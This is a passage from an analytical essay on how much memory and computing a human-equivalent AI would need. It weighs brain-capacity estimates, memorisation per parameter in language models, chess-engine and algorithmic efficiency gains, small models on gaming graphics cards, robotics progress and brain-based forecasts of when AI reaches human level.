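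The result was close to two bits a second for every kind of material. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would take in about 3 × 10^9 bits in 70 years. Landauer also allowed for forgetting, and separately estimated how much information people need for tasks that rely on memory. His figures came to around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. That is 800,000 times less than the total at one byte per synapse, but about eight times the memory a 286 can address.

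Merkle thought the estimate was probably right to within a factor of ten. It doesn't cover skills such as riding a bicycle, or the working memory that holds a thought in progress. A test can also miss things people remember but aren't asked about. Still, people who train their memories aren't dramatically faster. *One Minute Every Moment* describes the memory athlete Andrea Muzii memorising a 630-digit number within five minutes. That is about 2,000 bits, or seven bits a second, during a short burst of effort.

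### Byrnes's 10 gigabytes

Byrnes got a figure between Landauer's and the synapse count by comparing the brain with GPT-3:

- GPT-3's 175 billion parameters fill 700 gigabytes at four bytes each. Byrnes guessed that compression could reduce this to 100 gigabytes with little loss.
- He guessed that GPT-3 stores 100 times as much as any person about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and so on. A person's share would then fit in one gigabyte.
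- From brain scans and studies of brain injuries, he judged that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores this kind of information. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the total is 10 gigabytes.

Ten gigabytes is 8 × 10^10 bits, which is less than a thousandth of a bit for each of 10^14 synapses. As a check, Byrnes calculated that someone would have to store 100 bits every second for 25 years, day and night, to accumulate that much. He thought this rate was, if anything, too high, and other measurements suggest he was right:

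| Rate | What happens at that rate | Total over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits/s | People memorise test material | 0.2 GB |
| 10 bits/s | People think consciously | 1 GB |
| 39 bits/s | Speech conveys information | 4 GB |
| 100 bits/s | Byrnes's assumption | 10 GB |

The 39-bit figure comes from *One Minute Every Moment*, and the 10-bit figure comes from a paper by Zheng and Meister. Another paper, *life at 10 bits per second* (2026), calls theirs controversial. Meister is the biologist who advised Open Philanthropy on the retina. But speech and conscious thought don't limit everything the brain learns. The senses deliver gigabits a second, and people may store a lot that never passes through conscious thought, such as how to keep their balance or what a familiar face looks like from the side.

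Byrnes replied to this in a footnote, noting that programs already recognise speech, analyse images and control robots at least decently. He believes each of these programs could be compressed to less than a gigabyte. This makes it less likely that hidden skills take up hundreds of gigabytes, but a program that does a job decently may store less than a person who does it well.

The factor of 100 between GPT-3 and a person is the weakest step. Cannell, who read a draft, found it implausible because people are more capable than GPT-3. Byrnes answered that people's main advantage is their ability to work out how to do things they have never done, which he attributed more to how people learn than to how much they have stored. He accepted that some of this ability might be stored knowledge about how to learn, but he didn't estimate how much. If the true factor were 10, his total would be 100 gigabytes.

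### Kim Peek and the correction to 100 gigabytes

In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised 9,000 or 12,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text would take about 3 gigabytes if Peek stored whole words instead of letters. But Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress, and nobody knows whether he stored images of the pages too.

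The text alone may take less memory than Byrnes thought. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter for English, since most letters are easy to predict from the ones before. If a book has 500,000 letters, 9,000 to 12,000 books contain 0.6 to 1.1 gigabytes. That is several times Landauer's figure for a lifetime, but well within Byrnes's original 10 gigabytes, so Peek's books don't require the new limit. They also show that a human brain can hold more than ordinary people seem to use, and that Byrnes had little evidence for the upper end of his range.

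A human-equivalent program doesn't need to remember as much as Peek did. His memory was an extreme case, since most scientists can't recite thousands of books. It would matter more to the estimate if ordinary brains store as much as Peek's did but retrieve less of it.

### What a language model stores per parameter

Byrnes had to guess how much information GPT-3's parameters hold, and researchers have since measured this in smaller models. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on strings of random tokens. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has memorised them. If someone can use a trained model to encode a string in 300 bits, the model must have stored the other 404.

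Morris and colleagues gave each model more and more strings until the total it memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not increase how much the model could memorise.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the test and got 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the parameters of a small model. Adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model, stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per parameter, depending on where in the model they were. Readings taken after a sixteenth of the training were 14% to 34% lower. Other tests give lower figures. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 bits for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to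 Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for models that had to memorise random labels.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could hold up to 79 gigabytes, which is close to Byrnes's guess of 100 gigabytes. This assumes that GPT-3 has the same limit per parameter as the models in the random-string tests, which had at most 20 million parameters. The measurements also give a model's maximum capacity, and GPT-3 may have learned less than that from its training text. They can't be used to test his factor of 100, because nobody has measured a person's knowledge in the same way.

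A neural network takes up more memory than the information it stores. If each parameter stores 3.6 bits of information, a network needs 22 billion parameters to store 10 gigabytes. With 16-bit parameters, it takes up 44 gigabytes, too much for an RTX 5090. With 8-bit parameters, it takes up 22 gigabytes and just fits on an RTX 4090, which has 24, if rounding the parameters doesn't erase any of the information. If each parameter stores only 2 bits, the network needs 40 billion parameters and is too big for either card unless each parameter takes up less than a byte. Landauer's 10^9 bits would need only 280 to 500 million parameters, which would fit on any recent gaming card.

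Byrnes's use of one compression factor for everything a model knows now looks too simple. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked language models up to 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Larger models answered more of them correctly, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. The number of parameters needed for reasoning, by contrast, has kept falling. Li's explanation is that a program can derive an answer by reasoning, but not the year a particular club began. If there are 500 plausible years, recording the right one takes about nine bits, however good the program is.

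People know far fewer facts than large language models store, so a human-equivalent program is more likely to fit in a PC's memory. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. No person knows nearly that much, and a program could look up rarely needed facts on the PC's disk.

### Stored information and storage capacity

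Byrnes also corrected a confusion between how much information a memory contains and how much it could contain. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on a single word fragment has an enormous capacity but almost no useful knowledge. Byrnes's figure of 10 gigabytes was for useful knowledge. A commenter had objected that the hard question is how much capacity a human-level program needs, and that Byrnes had assumed the answer by starting from a language model.

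Byrnes later explained the spare capacity as an aid to learning. He suggests that the brain acts on a small set of beliefs while tracking a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would explain why training a large model and then compressing it gives better results than training a small one from the start. Developers can discard the failed hypotheses once training is over.

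Landauer had speculated along similar lines in 1986 that people might owe their flexible and creative recall to having much more capacity than they need for storage. He distinguished what people remember from their capacity in the title of his reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (Landauer, 1988). His estimate of a billion bits is therefore not evidence that a program could learn like a person with 125 megabytes of memory.

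Some of the brain's extra synapses may hold copies of the same information. The primary visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling its own part of the view, and Byrnes thinks each has to learn to detect edges separately. A program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. He also points out that a synapse both stores information and computes with it. If the brain uses one fact in 1,000 calculations, it might need 1,000 synapses to hold that fact everywhere it is needed, whereas a computer can fetch a single copy 1,000 times.

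### Whether compact storage costs computation

Cannell's main objection was that compressing the brain's memory would make the program slower. In his example, a program can store a three-dimensional scene in the parameters of a small neural network, but then it has to use all of them to work out what is at a single point. Storing the scene as a branching index takes much more memory, but the program can find a point by following one branch. Cannell thinks the brain works more like the index, with a huge number of synapses of which few are active at once. If so, a program with the same knowledge in 10 gigabytes would need more operations per thought than the brain, and the estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s could be too low for it.

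Byrnes replied that if this were true, the brain should need far fewer operations than GPT-3 to do comparable work. His comparison of GPT-3 processing a word fragment with a person thinking for 0.3 seconds suggests that the brain needs more. Even after his count for GPT-3 is corrected, that compact model needs only about a third of the brain's 3 × 10^12 operations. When it runs without learning, it needs about 3.5 × 10^11, or roughly a ninth.

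Cannell's lowest figure for the brain's language areas would instead mean that the brain uses less computation than GPT-3, but by less than a factor of three. Yet a tenth of the brain's synapses is 10^13, nearly 60 times GPT-3's number of parameters. The comparison is rough, but such a small saving is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain needs 100 terabytes mainly to save computation. Cannell thinks the extra synapses help mostly with learning.

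Changes in language models partly support Cannell's view. GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every word fragment. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which are divided into many sections and use only a few at a time. Li found that the total number of parameters in such a model is a better predictor of how many facts it stores than the number it uses at each step. Extra memory can therefore save operations, as Cannell says. But computers can do this as well as brains can, and developers can choose how much memory to use.

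### Fetching it fast enough

The RTX 4090 reads about 10^12 bytes a second from its memory. Dividing this by the size of the program's memory gives the number of times a second it could read everything:

| Program's memory | Time to read it all | Complete reads per second | Fits in the card's 24 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 0.01 s | 100 | Yes |
| 100 GB | 0.1 s | 10 | No |
| 100 TB | 100 s | 0.01 | No |

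An RTX 5090 reads its memory 1.8 times as fast and holds 32 gigabytes, which doesn't change any of the answers in the last column. Byrnes thought 100 complete reads a second would very probably be enough for thinking at human speed. People take about a tenth of a second to recognise an image, and in that time the slower card could read 10 gigabytes ten times.

Byrnes's margin for error in bandwidth covers an increase from 10 to 100 gigabytes, since a card that could hold 100 gigabytes would still read it all ten times a second. His margin may not cover the increase in capacity. Five RTX 4090s could hold 100 gigabytes, but one cannot, so a PC with a single card would have to keep most of the program in main memory, where the card can fetch data only at a small fraction of its normal speed.

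A human-equivalent program might not need to fetch knowledge from main memory often. Byrnes points out that people sometimes fail to notice that a painting resembles a drawing they know until someone mentions the drawing. If the brain checked everything it knew against every new sight, no one would need the reminder. He concludes that most of a person's knowledge is idle at any moment. A program built the same way could keep the knowledge it was using on the graphics card and load the rest when needed. Mixture-of-experts models already leave most of their parameters idle at each step, but they may need a different selection for the next word fragment, so a slow connection to main memory could still limit their speed.

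If the program needs 100 terabytes, holding it in memory would take more than 4,000 RTX 4090s. Meeting the bandwidth requirement would take far fewer, since by Cannell's count 100 cards could fetch a byte for every synaptic event.

Byrnes's estimate also allows little memory for short-term information. A program might need to record how recently each of the cortex's 20 billion neurons had fired. At one byte per neuron, this record would take 20 gigabytes, twice Byrnes's original figure for everything a person knows, though he considered the amount small. Updating every byte 100 times a second would mean writing 2 × 10^12 bytes a second, twice what an RTX 4090 can manage. A program that did the cortex's job without representing individual neurons, as Byrnes expects, would not need this record.

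Learning on the job could be harder to fit. Byrnes considers it essential to AGI, so the program couldn't discard its unlikely hypotheses when training ended. He guesses that fewer than 1% of synaptic events involve updating these hypotheses. One per cent of 10^14 events a second, at one byte each, is 10^12 bytes a second, which would use all of an RTX 4090's bandwidth. The hypotheses would also take up memory, and Byrnes doesn't estimate how much. He said that understanding this point turned a vague worry about Cannell's criticism into a specific one, that memory bandwidth might be a serious constraint. He still expects it won't be, and thinks researchers would have many ways around it if it were.

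## What better code has achieved on fixed hardware

A PC's speed and memory limit the programs it can run, but how well it performs within those limits depends on the code. The cleanest measurements of this come from chess. Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses, put people and programs on one scale, and an experimenter can limit a modern program to the speed of an old computer.

### Chess on old computers

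*Measuring hardware overhang* describes an experiment with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of the late 2010s. The experimenter simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slower versions of itself and a series of older programs, limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine in each game, and used old benchmark results to convert these limits roughly to MIPS. Stockfish played at Kasparov's rating of 2,850 with 68 MIPS. The 100 MHz version of Intel's 486 chip, from 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS, so an ordinary desktop computer with the right program could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

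Moravec's cross-check rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times as much. The experimenter claims a saving of only 100 to 1,000 times, based on a comparison with the best ordinary chess programs of each period. The saving looks larger in a comparison with Deep Blue because Deep Blue was wasteful. According to an analysis quoted in Coding Horror's *Chess*, it spent a lot of time evaluating bad moves, whereas a later program, Deep Fritz, looked about as far ahead by following only the strongest lines.

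The result undermines Moravec's cross-check, which estimated that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of 1/30. Against Stockfish, the same reasoning would have given 1/1,500,000. The near-agreement in 1997 therefore depended on how much computing Deep Blue's method wasted.

The figure of 68 MIPS is rough, because the experiment simulated a 486 instead of running Stockfish on a real one, and the simulated machine kept the memory of a modern computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* gives Stockfish's usual setting as 128 megabytes, which was possible but uncommon on computers of the 486 era. The experimenter put the error in the speed estimates below 50%, but the published figures differ by more than that. In the first write-up, Stockfish needs a few thousand MIPS for a rating of 3,000. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives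 about the same rating for a 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997, which can complete at most three simple instructions per cycle, or 900 MIPS. Even if the 68 MIPS figure is wrong by a factor of several, Stockfish would still need much less computing power than Deep Blue.

The reverse test was less informative. In July 2021, Christiano asked how much computing an old program would need to match a new one. The experimenter ran Rebel 6, a 1990s program, on modern hardware against Stockfish, and it lost all 1,000 games. Modern speed clearly could not make up for old code, but we can't estimate the size of the gap from a match in which Rebel 6 never won or drew.

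Better code also saves less computation on slower machines. At the speed of a 386, the chip before the 486, Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrank, since even an excellent method can do little with so few instructions. Stockfish 11, a newer version, was another 150 points stronger at modern speeds, but the experimenter expected diminishing returns on a 486 and guessed that the total saving would stay below a factor of 1,000. This weakens chess as support for Yudkowsky's claim about a 1995 home computer, because that claim requires a factor of millions.

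### Why general thinking may allow smaller savings

A chess program can work out the exact consequences of any move, and it often needs to examine only a few replies to establish that a move is bad and skip the rest of that line. Someone planning a research project can't rule out most options so easily, because the consequences are uncertain and may take months to appear. Improvements to chess programs are also easier to test. Stockfish's developers decide whether to keep a change by playing thousands of games between the old and new versions. There is no test nearly as quick or clear for whether a program has become a better scientist.

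Stockfish 8 relies on rules that people wrote and tuned, while the programs with the broadest abilities are neural networks. The experimenter also tried Leela Chess Zero, which uses a network to judge positions, and found that it scaled down worse, needing about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000. That difference is small beside a saving of a factor of 100 or more. Memory may be the more serious obstacle, since some old machines could not hold the network.

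Finding efficient code can take much more computing than running it. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances in AI and concluded that the largest ones needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. Programmers in 1994 had 486s fast enough to run the chess program Stockfish, but they had no computers that could play the millions of test games used to develop it.

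### How fast language models are improving

Language models do a far wider range of work than chess programs, and researchers have measured how quickly the computing needed for a given level of performance falls. Most of these measurements cover training, but the savings factor applies to running a finished program.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate for training. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. The expected score of a model with capability C on a test of difficulty D is:

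score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α depends on how widely the test's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. They then related capability to F, the number of operations used in training:

C = k × ln F + b

The term b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times fewer operations. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models and that k averaged 0.168, so the number of operations needed for the same capability fell about sixfold a year.

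The estimate depends heavily on k, which they could measure only in three families of Meta's Llama models:

| Family | k | Yearly saving in training | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

They trusted the Llama 3.1 result least but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their overall range runs from no saving to a fiftyfold saving. They also assumed that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, but had too little data to test this.

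Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published a much higher figure the same month. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how much less training later developers need each year to match an existing model. For each level on an index of test scores, its author listed every model that had reached that level with less training than any before it, then fitted a line through them. The median saving across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Allowing for other evidence, the author expected a saving of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 2-fold and 200-fold.

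Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the result was due to two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and still got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that claim. He still thought the method overstated progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to running. A model that takes less computation to train but writes ten times as much for each answer needs a faster PC.

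The most direct evidence on running costs is the price of getting a given test score. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that this price fell five- to tenfold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers explain part of the fall. To remove their effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone may download and host, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their figure of 3.22-fold for a test of graduate-level science and notes that the rate depends strongly on the score chosen.

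| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training | 6 times (range 1–50) |
| MIRI | Training, when catching up with an earlier model | 16–60 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running | About 3 times |

The first and last rows can be reconciled because developers commonly increase a model's size and its training data together, so training computation grows with the square of the model's size. A sixfold saving in training computation then corresponds to a model about 2.4 times smaller, which takes about 2.4 times fewer operations to run.

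If running costs fell threefold a year, they would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, but they probably can't keep falling at that rate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes attributes most of the saving to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Progress in small models could therefore stall if developers stopped building better large ones. He also argues that much other work has a natural limit. For example, a program can't use more than 100% of a chip's speed or store a parameter in less than one bit. He estimates that the core learning method has improved less than tenfold in the roughly eight years since the arrival of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and his breakdown relies on other people's measurements.

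Byrnes's example is nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, tuning the code to the hardware 2.5 and better training text 8. On that guess, better code, meaning the learning methods and the tuning together, contributed a factor of 12.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. The source of a saving hardly matters to someone with a PC as long as the finished model is small, but it matters for predicting further savings, because good data may run out for reasons unrelated to programming.

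### What one graphics card can run

Developers now release capable models small enough for a single gaming card. Dated scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, show how they compare with larger ones:

| Date | Model for one card | Score | Larger model on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 53 | OpenAI's o1 (December 2024): 52 |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | OpenAI's GPT-5, medium setting (August 2025): 42 |
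| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B | 52 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the leader: 63 |

The company has changed its tests over time, so scores are comparable only within a row. The first row uses data from Epoch AI, which found in 2025 that models that run on one card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The second row, from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), suggests a similar delay of up to eight months, though GPT-5 does better at its higher settings.

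Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters and scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the same version of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters scored only one point more than Qwen3.8 27B (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). By November 2026 Artificial Analysis had moved to a new index, on which Qwen3.8 27B scored 303, just behind Nanbeige4.3-33B at 306 (Artificial Analysis, *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*). K2 Horizon, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 263, while Google's Gemma 4 31B, which had been among the best models of its size in April, scored 254.

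Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the delay in ordinary use may be longer than test scores suggest. When a small model scores as well as one sixty times larger, there is reason to suspect some such tuning.

A model of this size uses surprisingly little arithmetic. Suppose it has 30 billion active parameters, meaning parameters that it uses for every word fragment, and produces 50 fragments a second:

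30 × 10^9 parameters × 2 operations × 50 fragments per second = 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is 3% of Moravec's 10^14 and 0.3% of Carlsmith's 10^15. By the retina-based estimate, it is about enough for two cats.

Real speeds are close to the example. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reports 20 fragments a second from one card with one piece of software and nearly 60 with another, a small example of better code speeding up fixed hardware. The parameters, at four bits each, fill about 17 gigabytes, and the card reads all of them for each fragment. At 60 fragments a second, that is roughly a terabyte a second, more than half the card's memory bandwidth, while its arithmetic units run at about 3% of their 32-bit peak.

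The card works less well for long tasks. With the faster software, it could handle only about 38,000 tokens (fragments of text) at once, while the model's limit is 262,000. Using the full length at good speed took two cards, in a system that would cost over $13,000.

Qwen3.8 27B also generates a lot of text before it answers. It produced 160 million tokens (word fragments) to complete Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with a median of 43 million for similar models. At 60 tokens a second, one card working on one question at a time would take a month to finish the tests. A program that tries many lines of reasoning may reach the right answer too slowly to count as human-equivalent.

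Developers are also working around the card's limited memory. *12GB 显存显卡跑 125B Qwen3.8 模型*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a program that runs a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters on an RTX 5070, a cheaper card with 12 gigabytes. The program keeps the whole model in the PC's main memory and copies only its most frequently used sections to the card. A smaller model predicts the next few fragments, and the large one checks them. Byrnes proposed a similar arrangement for a human-level program. The program reached 94 fragments a second with the parameters cut to about two bits each, and 53 with about three. These speeds don't measure how much ability the model lost from these cuts.

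### What these models can and cannot do

Small models compare best with people on knowledge. In July 2025, Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 71% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test on which people with doctorates in the relevant subject score around 65% to 70%. No one person could do as well in all the subjects. The model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each fragment, so at 50 fragments a second it needs 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or 0.3% of Moravec's figure. The index on which Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 also includes scientific programming and practical command-line tasks, so that model's strengths extend beyond recalling facts.

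Long tasks are harder for AI models. METR, an organisation that tests these models, measures them by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale predicts this length fairly well, and their formula gives about three hours for GPT-5 at its high setting. A small model with similar test scores might do about as well, unless tuning for the tests has inflated its scores. But a program that succeeds half the time on three-hour tasks would get through a 40-hour project without a fatal mistake only about once in 10,000 attempts, if the chance of such a mistake stayed constant throughout. A human-equivalent program would need to notice and repair its mistakes, as people often do over a week's work.

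These models also don't learn from experience as an employee does. Training ends before the user downloads the model, and its parameters stay fixed afterward. It can use notes or earlier text while they fit in its working space, but solving a problem today doesn't make it better at similar problems next month. A user can train a small adapter on a PC, but this takes deliberate preparation, and the adapter holds far less than the model. Continual learning would require more computing and memory, but no existing method works well enough to measure how much more.

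The worked example shows that a program can do a substantial part of human intellectual work with 3% of the computing power Moravec estimated. It doesn't establish a savings factor of 33, because the program lacks some human abilities. Those abilities might need a better method and little more computing, or they might account for most of the brain's computing.

### Moravec's robots

The largest gap is in physical skill, and Moravec expected it to close first. In *Rise of the Robots*, he described four generations of general-purpose robots, each comparable to a more capable animal than the one before. His book *Robot* placed the generations about a decade apart.

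| Comparable animal | MIPS | Expected around | Main advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2010 | Does simple chores by following programs |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 2020 | Learns from success and failure |
| Monkey | 5 million | 2030 | Rehearses tasks in a mental simulation |
| Human | 100 million | 2040 | Reasons and generalises |

Hardware reached these levels of computing power earlier than the table projected. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 780 Ti, a $699 graphics card from November 2013, had a peak speed of about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, enough to reach the monkey level. The RTX 5090 reached the human level in 2025, fifteen years before the table's date.

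Robots did not keep pace. In 2024, the company Physical Intelligence described π0, a network of about 3 billion parameters that controlled robots as they folded laundry and cleared tables. Running on an RTX 4090, it could plan the next series of movements in under a tenth of a second. Its successor, π0.5, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in, though it still made mistakes. In October 2025, another company, 1X, began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, and planned to have people guide it remotely through chores it couldn't yet do. By 2026, robots had some of the learning ability that Moravec expected of mouse-level robots, and developers routinely trained them in simulation, as he expected for monkey-level robots. But they still couldn't do ordinary chores reliably, which he had expected of lizard-level robots.

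Computers acquired reasoning and general knowledge, which Moravec placed last, before they could do housework reliably. He had observed in the 1980s that adult reasoning is easier for computers than a small child's perception and movement. One explanation is that language models could learn from the enormous amount of reasoning people have written down, while almost no comparable record exists of touch and hand movements. If that is right, robots lack data more than computing power. If physical skill does take more computing, the retina-based estimate is too low for it, but there is little sign that computing speed limits the robots that already run on a fraction of one card's power.

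### Whether the brain can date human-level AI

In his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky uses Moravec's forecast to argue that this kind of forecasting is worthless. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected a supercomputer of that speed by 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed on time, and by 2009 five of the $500 graphics cards that Hall priced could in theory match it, but human-level AI did not follow.

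Beyond the energy comparison he gave Ngo, Yudkowsky argues that the computing needed for human-level AI depends on what programmers know, so forecasters cannot infer it from the brain. Programmers who understand very little might need far more than the brain uses, as evolution did when it searched blindly for a design, while those with a deep understanding might need far less. The brain's figure is just one point in that range, so the date when computers reach it has no special significance. He made the same objection to Cotra's brain-based forecast for Open Philanthropy, which gave a median date of around 2050. Her report allowed for better algorithms, but he thought the starting point was meaningless and that adjusting it would not help. Cotra moved her median to 2040 two years later.

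In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky defended the method by saying he used Cotra's work to put bounds on the date of human-level AI, not to pinpoint it. He argued that if developers will be able to afford enough computing to train a brain-sized model by brute force, human-level AI by that time is fairly likely even without a deep understanding of intelligence. A cleverer method would only bring the date forward. On this view, Yudkowsky's claim that good programs may need far less computing than the brain is not an objection, because it would make human-level AI by that time more likely.

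The reply works only if brute force can succeed with an affordable amount of computing, which Yudkowsky disputes. Moravec's 2010 date failed this way because researchers had the speed but no method for turning it into general ability. Cotra and Karnofsky were better placed because they wrote after neural networks had begun to improve steadily with more training. Ho and colleagues later found that capability grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training computation, as Karnofsky's argument requires. But their scale covers only what the tests measure, so it can't show whether the same method will produce learning from experience or physical skill.
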